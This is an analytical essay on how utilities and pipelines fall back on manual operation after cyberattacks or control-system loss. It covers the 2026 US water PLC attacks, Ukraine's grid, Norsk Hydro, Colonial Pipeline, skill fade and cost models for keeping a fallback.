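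Ukraine disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned test on February 24, 2022, hours before the invasion, and joined the continental European grid on March 16. It had spent years preparing to join, and the war brought the connection forward. A grid in that network has to help keep the shared frequency stable, which depends on power plants that adjust their output automatically.

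Physical destruction then became a larger threat than hacking. A crew can close a breaker by hand, but it can't restore a transformer that a missile has destroyed. The International Energy Agency reports that Ukraine has been moving toward decentralized electricity and heat generation, with mobile generators and underground control systems. Each small generator is a less valuable target than a large power station, but many of them can be harder to coordinate by hand, as Spanish operators found when restarting their grid. Moving control systems underground suggests that Ukraine means to keep using them.

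During the war, military jamming also blocked the GPS signals that the transmission grid's automation needed. Equipment at distant substations used these signals to synchronize its clocks to within a tiny fraction of a second, so that engineers could compare measurements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Episode 36*, Joe Marshall, a security specialist at the network equipment company Cisco, heard about the problem from the Ukrainians and looked for a technical fix. Cisco engineers eventually modified an industrial network switch to keep accurate time by itself when the GPS signal disappeared.

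## The attacks on American water systems in 2026

The people who attacked American water systems in July 2026 needed far less preparation than the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015, who had spent months inside the power companies' networks. Preparation was easier in 2026 because many of the controllers the attackers reached were on the open internet with a default password or none at all. The 2026 attacks did less harm, but they hit dozens of towns within a few days, and each town had to find out whether its staff could still run the equipment in person.

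### From Minnesota to a dozen states

On July 26 and 27, a coordinated attack hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a state announcement relayed in the City of Minnetonka's *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack* (2026). By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) raised the count to at least 12 states, citing unnamed sources.

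CISA gave the largest figure on August 21, when it reported malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July (Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* notes that this figure counts targets, so it may include failed attempts and several systems at one utility. Minnesota's figure is narrower because the state counted only systems where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in the technology, whether or not the water supply was affected (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, 2026).

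The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compiled its own tally from public reports. It counted 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces the tally and suggests that the attackers chose Minnesota for its prominence in that year's elections. The FBI and EPA notice suggests another possible explanation. Outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one customer could work on another. Neither explanation is established for Minnesota.

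### Locked out of the controllers

A pump station or water tower is often far from the control room, and a cellular modem is a cheap way to reach the PLC there. In the July attacks, the modem commonly connected the PLC straight to the internet, with nothing in between to check who was connecting. Once the attackers reached a controller, they changed its network address and password. Control room staff could no longer reach the device at its old address, and those who found the new one couldn't log in.

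The FBI and EPA explained that the consequences depended on what the PLC did. A utility lost only a reading if the PLC reported a tank level, but it could lose a pump if the PLC ran one and nobody could switch to manual operation. At least one organization also found changes to the programs in its controllers at several sites. This is more worrying than a changed password because equipment with an altered program may appear to work normally.

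Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell its customers to boil their water. CISA (2026) said in a July 30 alert that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The most damaging attack in the CSIS tally was in Georgia, where attackers locked operators out and shut down a pump station. CSIS rated it "medium" and every other attack lower. It was probably the attack in Clayton County, outside Atlanta. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a pump station there failed in the middle of the night and officials issued a brief boil-water advisory.

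CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026) credits quick manual overrides and backup water supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. This claim is slightly too strong, since the FBI received reports of flooding. It is also hard to tell how much manual fallback helped, because the attacks were mild, with actions such as changing passwords that disrupt work but don't damage pumps.

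In Maple Plain, Minnesota, an ordinary fault did more harm than the hackers did. On July 11, two weeks before the attacks, the radio link between a water tower and the treatment plant failed, and someone had disabled the alarms that should have reported it. The town lost pressure and issued a precautionary boil-water advisory, according to the City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). When the attack disrupted some of the town's automatic controls on July 27, staff noticed early in the morning, watched the system around the clock and kept the water flowing, according to the City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident* (2026). The mayor declared a local emergency, but residents did not have to boil their water. The attack may have done less harm mainly because this time people knew something was wrong.

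### How firm is the link to Iran?

The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28. In April, federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting PLCs in American infrastructure. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) updated the warning on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks.

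Within days of the attacks, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was likely responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reported that by August 10 the agencies were confident that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, was behind the campaign. They had not formally attributed it, partly because officials disagreed about which group within the Guard was responsible. One person familiar with the matter thought there might also be some reluctance to contradict President Trump, who had said that Iran was probably not the culprit.

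Accounts conflict on whether anyone claimed the attacks. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guard, claimed responsibility. McLaughlin reported on August 12 that neither the group nor the Iranian government had done so. A claim wouldn't prove much, since CSIS notes that Iranian hackers like to exaggerate their successes.

On August 24 the Treasury sanctioned five Iranians over alleged cyberattacks and thefts targeting infrastructure, government offices and digital assets, according to Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026). Four of them also faced charges in a case about the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organization. The sanctions don't amount to an attribution of the July attacks. Iran is probably behind the campaign as a whole, but the evidence is weaker for any single town, because investigators haven't shown publicly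 that one attacker was responsible for every incident.

### Braham

Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees. On the morning of July 27, a plant operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't pumping. Mayor Nate George told MPR News that there was power but no controls. The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant.

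In the meantime, the town used the water stored in its tower. The tower usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), but it can't have been full that morning, and the city asked residents to use less water.

George said the outage lasted about 90 minutes, McLaughlin says a couple of hours, and Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattack Targets Dozens of Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) gives "nearly two hours". These times may be counted from when the operator noticed the problem. If the well had stopped during the night, the plant was down for longer.

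The meaning of "manual" in Braham is less clear. McLaughlin writes that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump. George said that public works isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant. Restoring a backup normally means reloading a good copy of the software, so the plant's own controls may have been working again by lunchtime. The following week, George said that staff were running the plant manually instead of remotely, and that nobody could change anything without being inside it, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). That description fits a plant that had gone back to local control, where a PLC might still have been starting the pump automatically.

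Braham is useful for testing the hypothesis because its plant stayed off the internet after it was running again. Unlike the Ukrainian companies, whose converters were ruined, Braham seems to have had working equipment within two hours. *Protecting utilities, never finished, never enough* (Schuldt, 2026) reports that the city kept the plant offline to prevent more attacks and was still running it manually on August 8. The mayor gave distrust as the reason for this choice.

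The choice put more work on two people. If each works 40 hours a week and their shifts never overlap, they cover 80 of the week's 168 hours. The plant can presumably run between visits, but one of them has to drive in to make any adjustment at night. George said that another employee or new security technology would strain a budget that relies heavily on state aid, which had stayed flat while costs rose.

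### Plymouth and Minot

Overnight on Sunday, July 26, Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, lost contact with two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage up from low ground. Only equipment on cellular connections had trouble. The affected PLCs tracked water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms. The city never lost its water supply.

Crews disconnected the devices and used manual procedures until they restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). That was roughly a day and a half. The city didn't say whether crews operated the pumps by hand or drove around to check on them. A lift station without its modem may keep pumping whenever its well fills, but if it stops, no alarm goes out and sewage can back up. Checking 14 stations in person takes a lot of driving, even if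 the pumps run on their own.

A different kind of attack hit Minot, North Dakota, four months before the July campaign, and no public evidence links the two. On March 14, staff at the city's water treatment plant, which serves about 80,000 people in Minot and nearby communities, found ransomware on the SCADA server. Ransomware locks a computer to make its owner pay for access. The message on the screen included no price, and the city paid nothing. Staff unplugged the server and followed manual procedures for about 16 hours, which meant frequent trips to read gauges, according to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*.

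So the plant's staff lost their central view of it, but there is no sign that they had to run the pumps by hand. City spokesperson Jennifer Kleen compared the SCADA system to a dashboard and said that staff usually read the gauges in person anyway, only less often, according to StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack*. Like the Ukrainian crews, they relied on something they already did. The manual period ended when the city installed an old server to use while it prepared a new one.

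### Do staff shortages create the exposure?

At a small water utility, a worker shortage could lead to a cyberattack. A town that can't hire enough operators installs remote control, which lets a few people watch many sites but also exposes the equipment to attack. After an attack, the town has to run the equipment in person, still without enough operators.

The best evidence for the first step comes from New Ulm, a Minnesota city that the attackers didn't hit. Brett Fleck, its utilities director, told Schuldt that monitoring every system without remote access would take more employees, plus consultants and a lot of money. For most cities, he said, remote monitoring with steadily updated security costs less. At least in Fleck's view, then, remote access replaces labor.

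But the evidence that labor scarcity drove the remote connections is thin. Fleck was comparing costs, and didn't say that New Ulm, or any of the towns attacked, connected its equipment because it couldn't find workers. A modem at a distant water tower saves driving even for a fully staffed utility. Contractors installed some of the modems, and CISA warned that utilities might have no record of them. CISA also said that the attackers went after utilities of all sizes, while a shortage of operators should mainly affect small ones. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many utilities, especially smaller ones, lack the staff to strengthen their defenses, but that is about protecting equipment that is already connected. A proper test would compare the number of exposed controllers at utilities that couldn't fill their jobs with the number at similar utilities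 that could.

A lack of resources can even lead a utility to stay offline. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin about deliberately leaving remote technology out of a wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. In Acemoglu's terms, remote control saves operators' labor but makes security specialists more valuable. A town short of both operators and security specialists might reasonably adopt remote control or do without it.

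The evidence that remote control increases exposure is much stronger, since the attackers got in through remote connections. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, has never connected its water system to outside networks. Roy Hesemann, its utilities director, has opposed connecting it since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and has turned down several suggestions to do so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The city was largely protected from the July campaign. New Ulm also escaped, although it has remote access, and it credits its firewall with keeping ordinary hackers out.

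A utility can also keep remote control without putting the PLC on the open internet, and CISA recommends routing the connection through a VPN or a gateway. Alpena Township, Michigan, was another victim of the July attacks. A proposal there to replace 15 old cellular modems with ones that support firewalls would cost $14,495, or less than $1,000 each, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). An extra operator would cost far more than that every year, so better modems are the cheapest option for a place like Alpena.

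The last step, a shortage of people to run the systems by hand, caused less trouble than it might have. Two people kept Braham's plant going for at least 12 days. A small town has few workers, but they also have few sites to visit, whereas Plymouth had 16 affected sites. As with the Ukrainian substations, the number of sites per qualified worker probably matters more than the size of the staff. A longer outage, or one in January, would have been harder to manage.

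### Advice to practice

In their nonbinding notice of July 30, the FBI and EPA advised operators to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually". They called this ability vital for restoring service quickly after an attack, and also recommended regular tests of backups and standby systems.

Fleck said that New Ulm's staff are trained to run their plant manually, but that switching to manual might not help if an attacker had already burned out a pump motor. The attempt to disable relays in Kyiv could have caused a more dangerous version of the same problem.

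In the notice, the agencies also recommended leaving a controller's key switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. They advised checking the program first, because the switch also locks in anything an intruder has already changed. Where the switch is physical, the pump can still run automatically, but someone has to turn the switch on site before the controller can be reprogrammed. A contractor who looks after controllers in many towns would therefore have to make a trip for each software update.

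It is unclear how many utilities followed the advice. Chris Harris, who runs the Arkansas Rural Water Association, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after the attacks the group had urged its members to take exposed control devices offline. He wasn't sure how many had done it, and said operators in a town of 300 tend to wonder why Iran would bother with them.

### Going back online

Most of the cities that described their plans wanted to restore automation. On the day of the attack, Maple Plain and South St. Paul said they were working to restore normal automated operations. Plymouth restored its own in about a day and a half.

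Alpena Township, with about 9,100 residents, took longer. The July 27 attack cut off remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, and the company that operates them had to reprogram controllers at several sites. Monitoring was working again by August 28, before the township had replaced its old modems. The supplier said those modems couldn't restrict connections to approved addresses, but the township's trustees had just postponed the decision on new ones until September. The township hasn't said what protects the system in the meantime.

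Minnesota classified the names of most affected systems as "nonpublic", and only four of the roughly 30 were publicly known in the first days, according to WNOV (2026). Braham was still under manual control when its status was last reported, on August 8. As of early December 2026, public information does not show how many systems have reconnected or how long the longest period of manual operation lasted.

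Braham had one of the smallest staffs of the towns with a known timeline, yet it stayed disconnected well after Plymouth had reconnected. If a lack of workers pushes utilities back to remote control, Braham should have been among the first to return. Its small staff may instead explain the delay, since a town with two public works employees has nobody to design a safer connection. In early August, Braham was still collecting federal advice and working out what it could afford.

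## What manual operation requires and what it costs to keep

Braham's two employees could run their water plant in person because its controls worked from inside the building, both of them could get there, they knew what to do, and the water stored in the tower gave them hours to do it.

The others are useless without the first, because a worker on site can't start a motor that responds only to software commands. The other three can partly make up for one another. More storage helps a small staff, since a tank that lasts 12 hours needs half as many visits as one that lasts six. A worker who can tell from a gauge what will happen next also makes fewer return trips.

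The condition about time is easiest to write as an inequality. People can prevent harm by hand only if

time before harm > time to notice + time to travel + time to act

Storage gives workers more time before a problem disrupts service. Losing SCADA increases the time they need to respond, because alarms stop arriving and a problem may go unnoticed until the next visit. If a worker checks a station every six hours, noticing a problem can alone take six hours.

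### Where it works and where it can't

| System | Control at the site | People | Skill | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tower and well | Yes, if the "hand" switch bypasses the PLC | A few for a small town | Simple | Hours to days |
| Distribution substation | Yes, if the breaker has a local control | Depends on substations per crew | Fresh where crews switch after storms | Hours for switching, a fraction of a second for faults |
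| Fuel pipeline | At some pumps, valves and tanks | Thin over long distances | Mostly older workers | Days for deliveries, seconds for pressure |
| Mobile network | Power and repairs only | Thousands of sites | Nobody can handle modern calls by hand | Milliseconds |
| Grid dominated by inverters | On/off switches and fixed settings | Very many small sites | Nobody can do the fast control by hand | Under a second |

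Of the five, the water tower leaves the most room for error, because gravity keeps up the pressure in the mains after the pump stops and nobody has to make second-by-second adjustments. Chlorine is harder to manage by hand. A person with a test kit samples the water only now and then, while an analyzer measures it continuously, so the town can keep its water running manually but will know less about its quality.

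A substation crew can take an hour to close a breaker by hand but still depends on automatic relays to clear faults fast enough, as crews did in Ukraine.

Fuel in the Colonial pipeline system, which runs from Texas to the New York area, moves at about 5 miles per hour, according to ABC 17 News' *Colonial Pipeline returns to ‘normal operations’ after restart*. At that speed it covers 120 miles a day, slow enough for people to track by telephone. But if someone closes a valve too quickly, a pressure surge can travel through the liquid at more than half a mile a second. A pipeline crew therefore needs relief valves that open automatically, and must agree on each step with the crews at other stations before acting.

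Nobody can run a mobile network by hand. Every millisecond, a 4G base station sets which phones can send and receive on which frequencies, while other computers check each phone's identity and track its location. A switchboard operator's skills would not help. People can refuel the generators at cell towers and replace broken parts, but any fallback has to be a different service, such as two-way radio, or a second set of automatic equipment.

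Inverters are electronic devices that turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Most modern wind turbines use them too. On an older grid, heavy spinning generators store energy that slows any change in frequency. Just after a loss of generation, the frequency f falls at a rate of roughly

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the grid's full capacity. Suppose that a European grid loses 5 percent of its generation. With H at 5 seconds, frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second and takes four seconds to drop from 50 to 49 hertz, where automatic equipment begins cutting off customers. With H at 1 second, it takes 0.8 seconds. (This ignores the automatic responses that would slow the fall.)

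Four seconds is also too short for a person to react, so people never did this job on the older grid. A governor on each turbine did it by admitting more steam or water when the machine slowed down. A governor can be a fairly simple device that needs no network, whereas an inverter depends on software for everything it does. Workers can switch inverters off or set them to a fixed output, but a grid needs some of them to keep adjusting. If operators no longer trust the inverters' software, they need other generators that can hold the frequency, or they have to leave the power off.

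### Restarting a grid without SCADA

In a joint study with NERC, the U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) asked eight organizations with major responsibilities for the high-voltage grid whether they could do what the Ukrainian crews had done. The study team looked for participants in different regions that it considered competent, that used SCADA routinely, and that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or similar emergencies. All eight agreed to take part, and the team promised not to reveal who had said what so that they could talk openly.

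The team assumed that a widespread blackout and the loss of SCADA had already happened together. It worked through several versions of this scenario with each participant, including one in which the control room had its screens but no data from some substations, and another in which SCADA was lost entirely. The team also read the restoration plans and visited all eight participants.

Every participant said it could still carry out its restoration plan, though more slowly and with more people. The generators that start first don't need SCADA to start. Specially trained staff join two islands of working grid at the substation itself, with or without SCADA. Operators at the power plant can also read and control frequency there. If an attacker had corrupted the digital controls of the generator holding an island's frequency, the participants would use another generator or build from another island.

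This is good evidence that the eight organizations had thought about the problem, but weaker evidence that they could solve it. FERC relied on documents, interviews and what participants had learned from drills, not on a test in an actual blackout. The sample also favored organizations likely to do well, so the result may not hold for a small utility that has never had a major blackout.

Without SCADA, one person has to operate the switches at a substation, and somebody has to keep reading the voltages to the control room over the phone or radio. Some participants planned to send a second worker for the readings once the switching was finished, so that the person qualified to switch could move to the next site. They would draw these extra workers from line maintenance and construction crews. One participant sorted its substations in advance into bases staffed around the clock, sites that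 those staff would visit on fixed routes, and sites that they would inspect only if there was a reason to.

The control room needs more people too. Some participants assign staff called "pinners" to put colored pins in a paper diagram of the grid to show which lines are live. Others log events, type voltage readings into a spreadsheet, or keep the regional coordinator informed so that the operators don't have to. Engineers run simulations of the next steps on separate computers, since the software that normally checks the grid's condition gets its data from SCADA.

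All eight participants estimated that a full restoration might take more than a day, depending on the event, and probably longer without SCADA. Substation batteries, which power the relays and the mechanisms that work the breakers, typically last at least eight hours. A crew that arrives after the batteries run down may not be able to operate the substation safely. Some participants had installed generators with fuel at the most important substations, and crews would turn off whatever they could to make the batteries last longer. One participant pointed out that even a priority fuel contract can fail if the delivery trucks are parked behind garage doors that need electricity.

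Most participants thought that traffic would delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Crews would usually work 12-hour shifts, and 16 hours at most. The buildings they worked in might have a cot or two but often lack enough food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels might have no power. Some participants found that lists of who would go where went out of date because of illness and vacations, and preferred to train several people for each job.

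Manual operation depends on voice communication. All eight utilities worried that public mobile networks, which have no manual fallback, would be overloaded, and those with satellite phones expected limited bandwidth and awkward delays. All eight also had their own wireless systems for field crews, so they did not have to rely on ordinary cell phones.

Participants said that if a cyberattack had caused the outage and might not be over, they might leave the restored areas as separate islands for a while. A second attack would then black out one island instead of the whole system. But each island would need its own reserves, since it could not draw power from neighboring areas.

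### Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline, the two best-known companies to fall back on manual work after ransomware attacks, had very different results. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with operations worldwide, is mostly a manufacturer, but like a utility, it had to choose whether to stop or carry on without its computers.

On the morning of March 19, 2019, Norsk Hydro told investors in *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019) that the attack had affected IT systems in most business areas and that it was switching to manual operations "as far as possible". The extent to which this was possible varied by division. According to Hydro, the divisions that mine bauxite, refine alumina, make primary metal, roll aluminum and produce energy kept output close to normal with "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminum into shapes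 for customers, did much worse.

One likely reason is that the plants need different amounts of information. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but an extrusion plant makes many shapes to order, so even workers who can run its machines by hand need to know what to make next, to what dimensions and for whom.

Existing staff did much of the work, and the BBC reported in 2019 that some long-retired employees came back to help run production lines the old way. So some of the manual skill the company relied on belonged to retirees who had no obligation to return.

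The estimated cost of the attack kept rising. Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge* put it at 300 million to 350 million kroner for the first quarter, when the attack also stopped some production. A later Hydro earnings release estimated 650 million to 750 million for the full year, and the company's final estimate was around 800 million, or about $92 million at Argus's exchange rate. This total covers the whole attack, so it doesn't measure what the manual work cost or how much more Hydro would have lost without it.

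### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its office network and shut down its whole pipeline. The pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Chief executive Joseph Blount told a U.S. Senate committee a month later that shutting down was worth it if there was even a "one percent chance" that the attackers had reached the operational technology. By then, the security company Mandiant had found no evidence that they had reached it, according to *Senate Hearing 117-429*.

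Colonial ran small parts of the system by hand. By May 10 it was manually operating Line 4, from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Woodbine, Maryland, for as long as the fuel already in storage lasted, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. It added some of the smaller branch lines on May 11. By that afternoon, more than four days into the shutdown, it had delivered about 41 million gallons in total, less than half of what it normally moves in one day. Some of that fuel may have come through lines that were not under manual control.

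Senator Josh Hawley asked Blount whether Colonial could run the whole pipeline manually. Blount said that the company had discussed it and that its operations team had concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker. Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12 and reported normal flows by May 17.

Much of the human effort went into checking the pipeline rather than moving fuel. Colonial kept the stopped pipeline under pressure so that it could restart sooner, so workers had to read gauges in the field. The company also couldn't rule out a physical attack at first, so more than 50 people walked and drove along about 5,000 miles of pipeline a day. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) put the company's workforce at about 950, or one employee for every six miles of pipe. More than 100 of those employees worked in IT.

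Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, part of which the Justice Department later recovered. In some states, half of the gas stations reported running out of gas as people rushed to fill their tanks, according to S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline begins restart process that will take several days* (2021). Colonial was still restoring seven of its finance systems in the week of the hearing.

This case doesn't fit well with the idea that distrust of a control system favors manual operation. Colonial distrusted its controls, but it shut down most of its operations and returned to automation as soon as it could. Manual operation replaced a small part of the lost service. It can do little to help in a six-day outage if starting it across the whole system takes longer than six days.

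### Skills that fade

Blount also told Hawley that many of the people who used to run pipelines manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial managed as much as it did only because a few were left. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had predicted this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. The operator also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something unusual has gone wrong.

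Bainbridge thought that knowledge would suffer as well as physical skill. People remember best what they use often, and they learn whether a way of handling the plant works by trying it. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in after the automation has failed doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

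In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation turned off. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practiced, could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft quite well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments.

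Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. But it covered only a few months before and after the introduction, which suggests that skill may fade in less than a generation.

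Neither study involved a utility. If the pilots are a good guide, though, a lineworker who hasn't closed a breaker by hand for years can probably still do it. The lineworker is more likely to have trouble knowing, without a screen, which breaker to close next and how that will affect the rest of the grid. A drill that only sends someone to turn a switch would not test this knowledge. Practicing with FERC's paper diagrams and colored pins would come closer to testing it.

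Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly on every shift, or using simulators where that would be too risky, although simulators can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of. One of FERC's participants learned from a drill that line and construction workers needed regular refreshers in taking substation readings, so training has to extend beyond the usual crews. The last irony in Bainbridge's paper is that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

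### Twenty stations, two people

A made-up example gives a sense of how much labor manual operation takes. Suppose that a utility has 20 pumping stations. Without remote control, each needs four visits a day, and each visit takes 45 minutes including the drive. The work comes to

20 × 4 × 0.75 hours = 60 hours a day

Two people working eight-hour shifts provide 16 hours in total. Each station needs three hours, so they can visit only five of the 20 stations. If one of them is sick, the other can visit two.

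Covering all 20 takes 7.5 people a day, or eight in practice. If each works five days out of seven, the utility needs 12 qualified employees for this job alone. On 12-hour shifts, like those in FERC's study, five people a day would be enough, but only for as long as they could sustain those shifts.

Even the five covered stations may have a problem at night. If the two shifts run back to back, nobody is on duty for the remaining eight hours, whereas four evenly spaced visits would be six hours apart. A station with only six hours of storage could therefore overflow or run dry before the morning shift arrives, even though the shifts provide enough hours in total.

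Cutting visits helps more than lengthening shifts. Suppose 12 of the 20 stations have simple float switches and large tanks, and can go a full day between checks. The work then falls to 33 hours, which five people can do in eight-hour shifts. This relies on keeping some local automation that needs no network, so the cheapest manual fallback may involve fairly little manual work.

### When it pays

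A utility that keeps this ability pays for it every year, in staff time, drills, local switches and spare parts, and needs it rarely. Let p be the chance in any one year that the utility loses a control system it can trust. The fallback is worth its cost if

p × (loss without it − loss with it) > yearly cost

Suppose such an event costs a utility $5 million without a fallback and $0.5 million with one, and the fallback costs $150,000 a year. The fallback saves $4.5 million each time the utility needs it, so it breaks even when the annual probability of an event is about 3.3 percent ($150,000 divided by $4.5 million), or one event every 30 years.

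The threshold changes when the fallback works less well or the outage gets worse. The figures below are also invented. They are based on the assumptions that every loss of control is of the kind described and that a utility with half its crew sick saves half as much.

| Situation | Loss without fallback | Loss with fallback | Threshold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $5 million | $0.5 million | 3.3% |
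| Half the crew sick | $5 million | $2.75 million | 6.7% |
| Neighbors under attack too, so no crews to borrow | $5 million | $2.5 million | 6.0% |
| Neighbors under attack, and outside repairs also come late | $10 million | $3 million | 2.1% |
| All of these together | $10 million | $6.5 million | 4.3% |

Sickness matters less than the second row suggests if it is unrelated to the attack. If a utility were missing half its crew for a tenth of the year, its threshold would rise only from 3.3 to about 3.5 percent. The danger is greater when staff shortages and attacks are linked, as when a pandemic keeps workers at home and pushes the utility to set up remote connections hastily, or when an attacker waits for a holiday.

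Simultaneous attacks can make a manual fallback either more or less worth keeping. They take away borrowed crews, which makes the fallback less effective, but they also raise demand for specialists and spare parts, so a utility with no fallback waits longer for help. In the fourth row, the second effect is larger, so the fallback is worth keeping at a lower p than in the base case, even though it works less well. In the worst case, attackers have prepared for manual restoration, as they seem to have done in Kyiv. Using the fallback could then cost more than waiting, and no value of p would justify rushing to use it.

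p is hard to estimate. The attacks of July 2026 targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems, equal to about 0.2 percent of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. In Minnesota, more than 30 of nearly 1,000 systems had confirmed malicious activity, a little over 3 percent, which is close to the threshold in the base case. Both figures come from one unusual year and count only attacks, but a failed radio link or a burned-out server can also leave a utility without controls it can trust.

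Prevention also affects whether a fallback is worth its cost. If a utility spends a few thousand dollars on safer modems and cuts its chance of losing control from 4 percent to 1 percent, the same $150,000 fallback is no longer worth buying by this test.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Colonial's customers and other drivers bore much of the cost of its shutdown. If the utility in the base case bears only 40 percent of the losses, the fallback saves it $1.8 million per event instead of $4.5 million, and its own threshold rises to 8.3 percent. When p is between 3.3 and 8.3 percent, the utility would save money by dropping the fallback, even though it is worth keeping once everyone's losses are counted.

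## Which changes last after the emergency

A utility pays for a manual fallback every year and may not use it for decades, so it may drop the fallback once people stop worrying about the last attack. Automation that a utility buys during a crisis keeps saving wages afterward. If this financial difference determines which changes last, emergencies of every kind leave infrastructure more automated in the long run, including those that first push it back to manual control.

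### Why automation should outlast the crisis

Suppose, using invented figures, that remote control for a group of pumping stations costs $200,000 to install and $15,000 a year to run, and saves $45,000 a year in wages. It would take almost seven years to pay for itself, so a cautious town might decide against it in ordinary times. Then half the crew falls ill and the town buys it anyway. When the crew comes back, the town can't recover the $200,000, so it only has to compare running costs of $15,000 a year with the $45,000 a year in wages that the equipment saves.

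Suppose an attack leads the same town to spend $200,000 on local switches and $45,000 a year on drills and extra staff. In a year without an attack, the annual spending brings no visible benefit. The fallback may still pass the break-even test, since a quiet year doesn't make the next attack less likely. But a manager who cancels the drills saves money immediately, while any loss may fall on a successor.

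Manual control can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. In November 2023 a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers shut down part of the water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff kept the water flowing by hand. In *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*, a feature for Idaho National Laboratory, Menser (2025) attributes their ability to do so to the old analog equipment at most American water systems and calls it "only a temporary advantage". Andrew Ohrt, a consultant at the engineering firm West Yost, told Menser that towns rarely build a water system from scratch but replace one component at a time, and that the new component's controls will be automated. A new pump can still have a hand switch that bypasses the programmable logic controller, but somebody has to ask and pay for it. The laboratory promotes its own design method as the remedy, and West Yost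 licenses a related one, so both have an interest in this forecast.

The cases only partly support the argument. The cotton counties that lost workers after the 1927 flood kept mechanizing for decades, and the Ukrainian distributors don't seem to have kept manual operation as the norm once they could automate again. But the New York Stock Exchange ran without its trading floor for two months in 2020 and then brought the brokers back. The number of industrial control systems that Shodan detected on the internet rose early in the pandemic but was lower in May 2021 than a year earlier.

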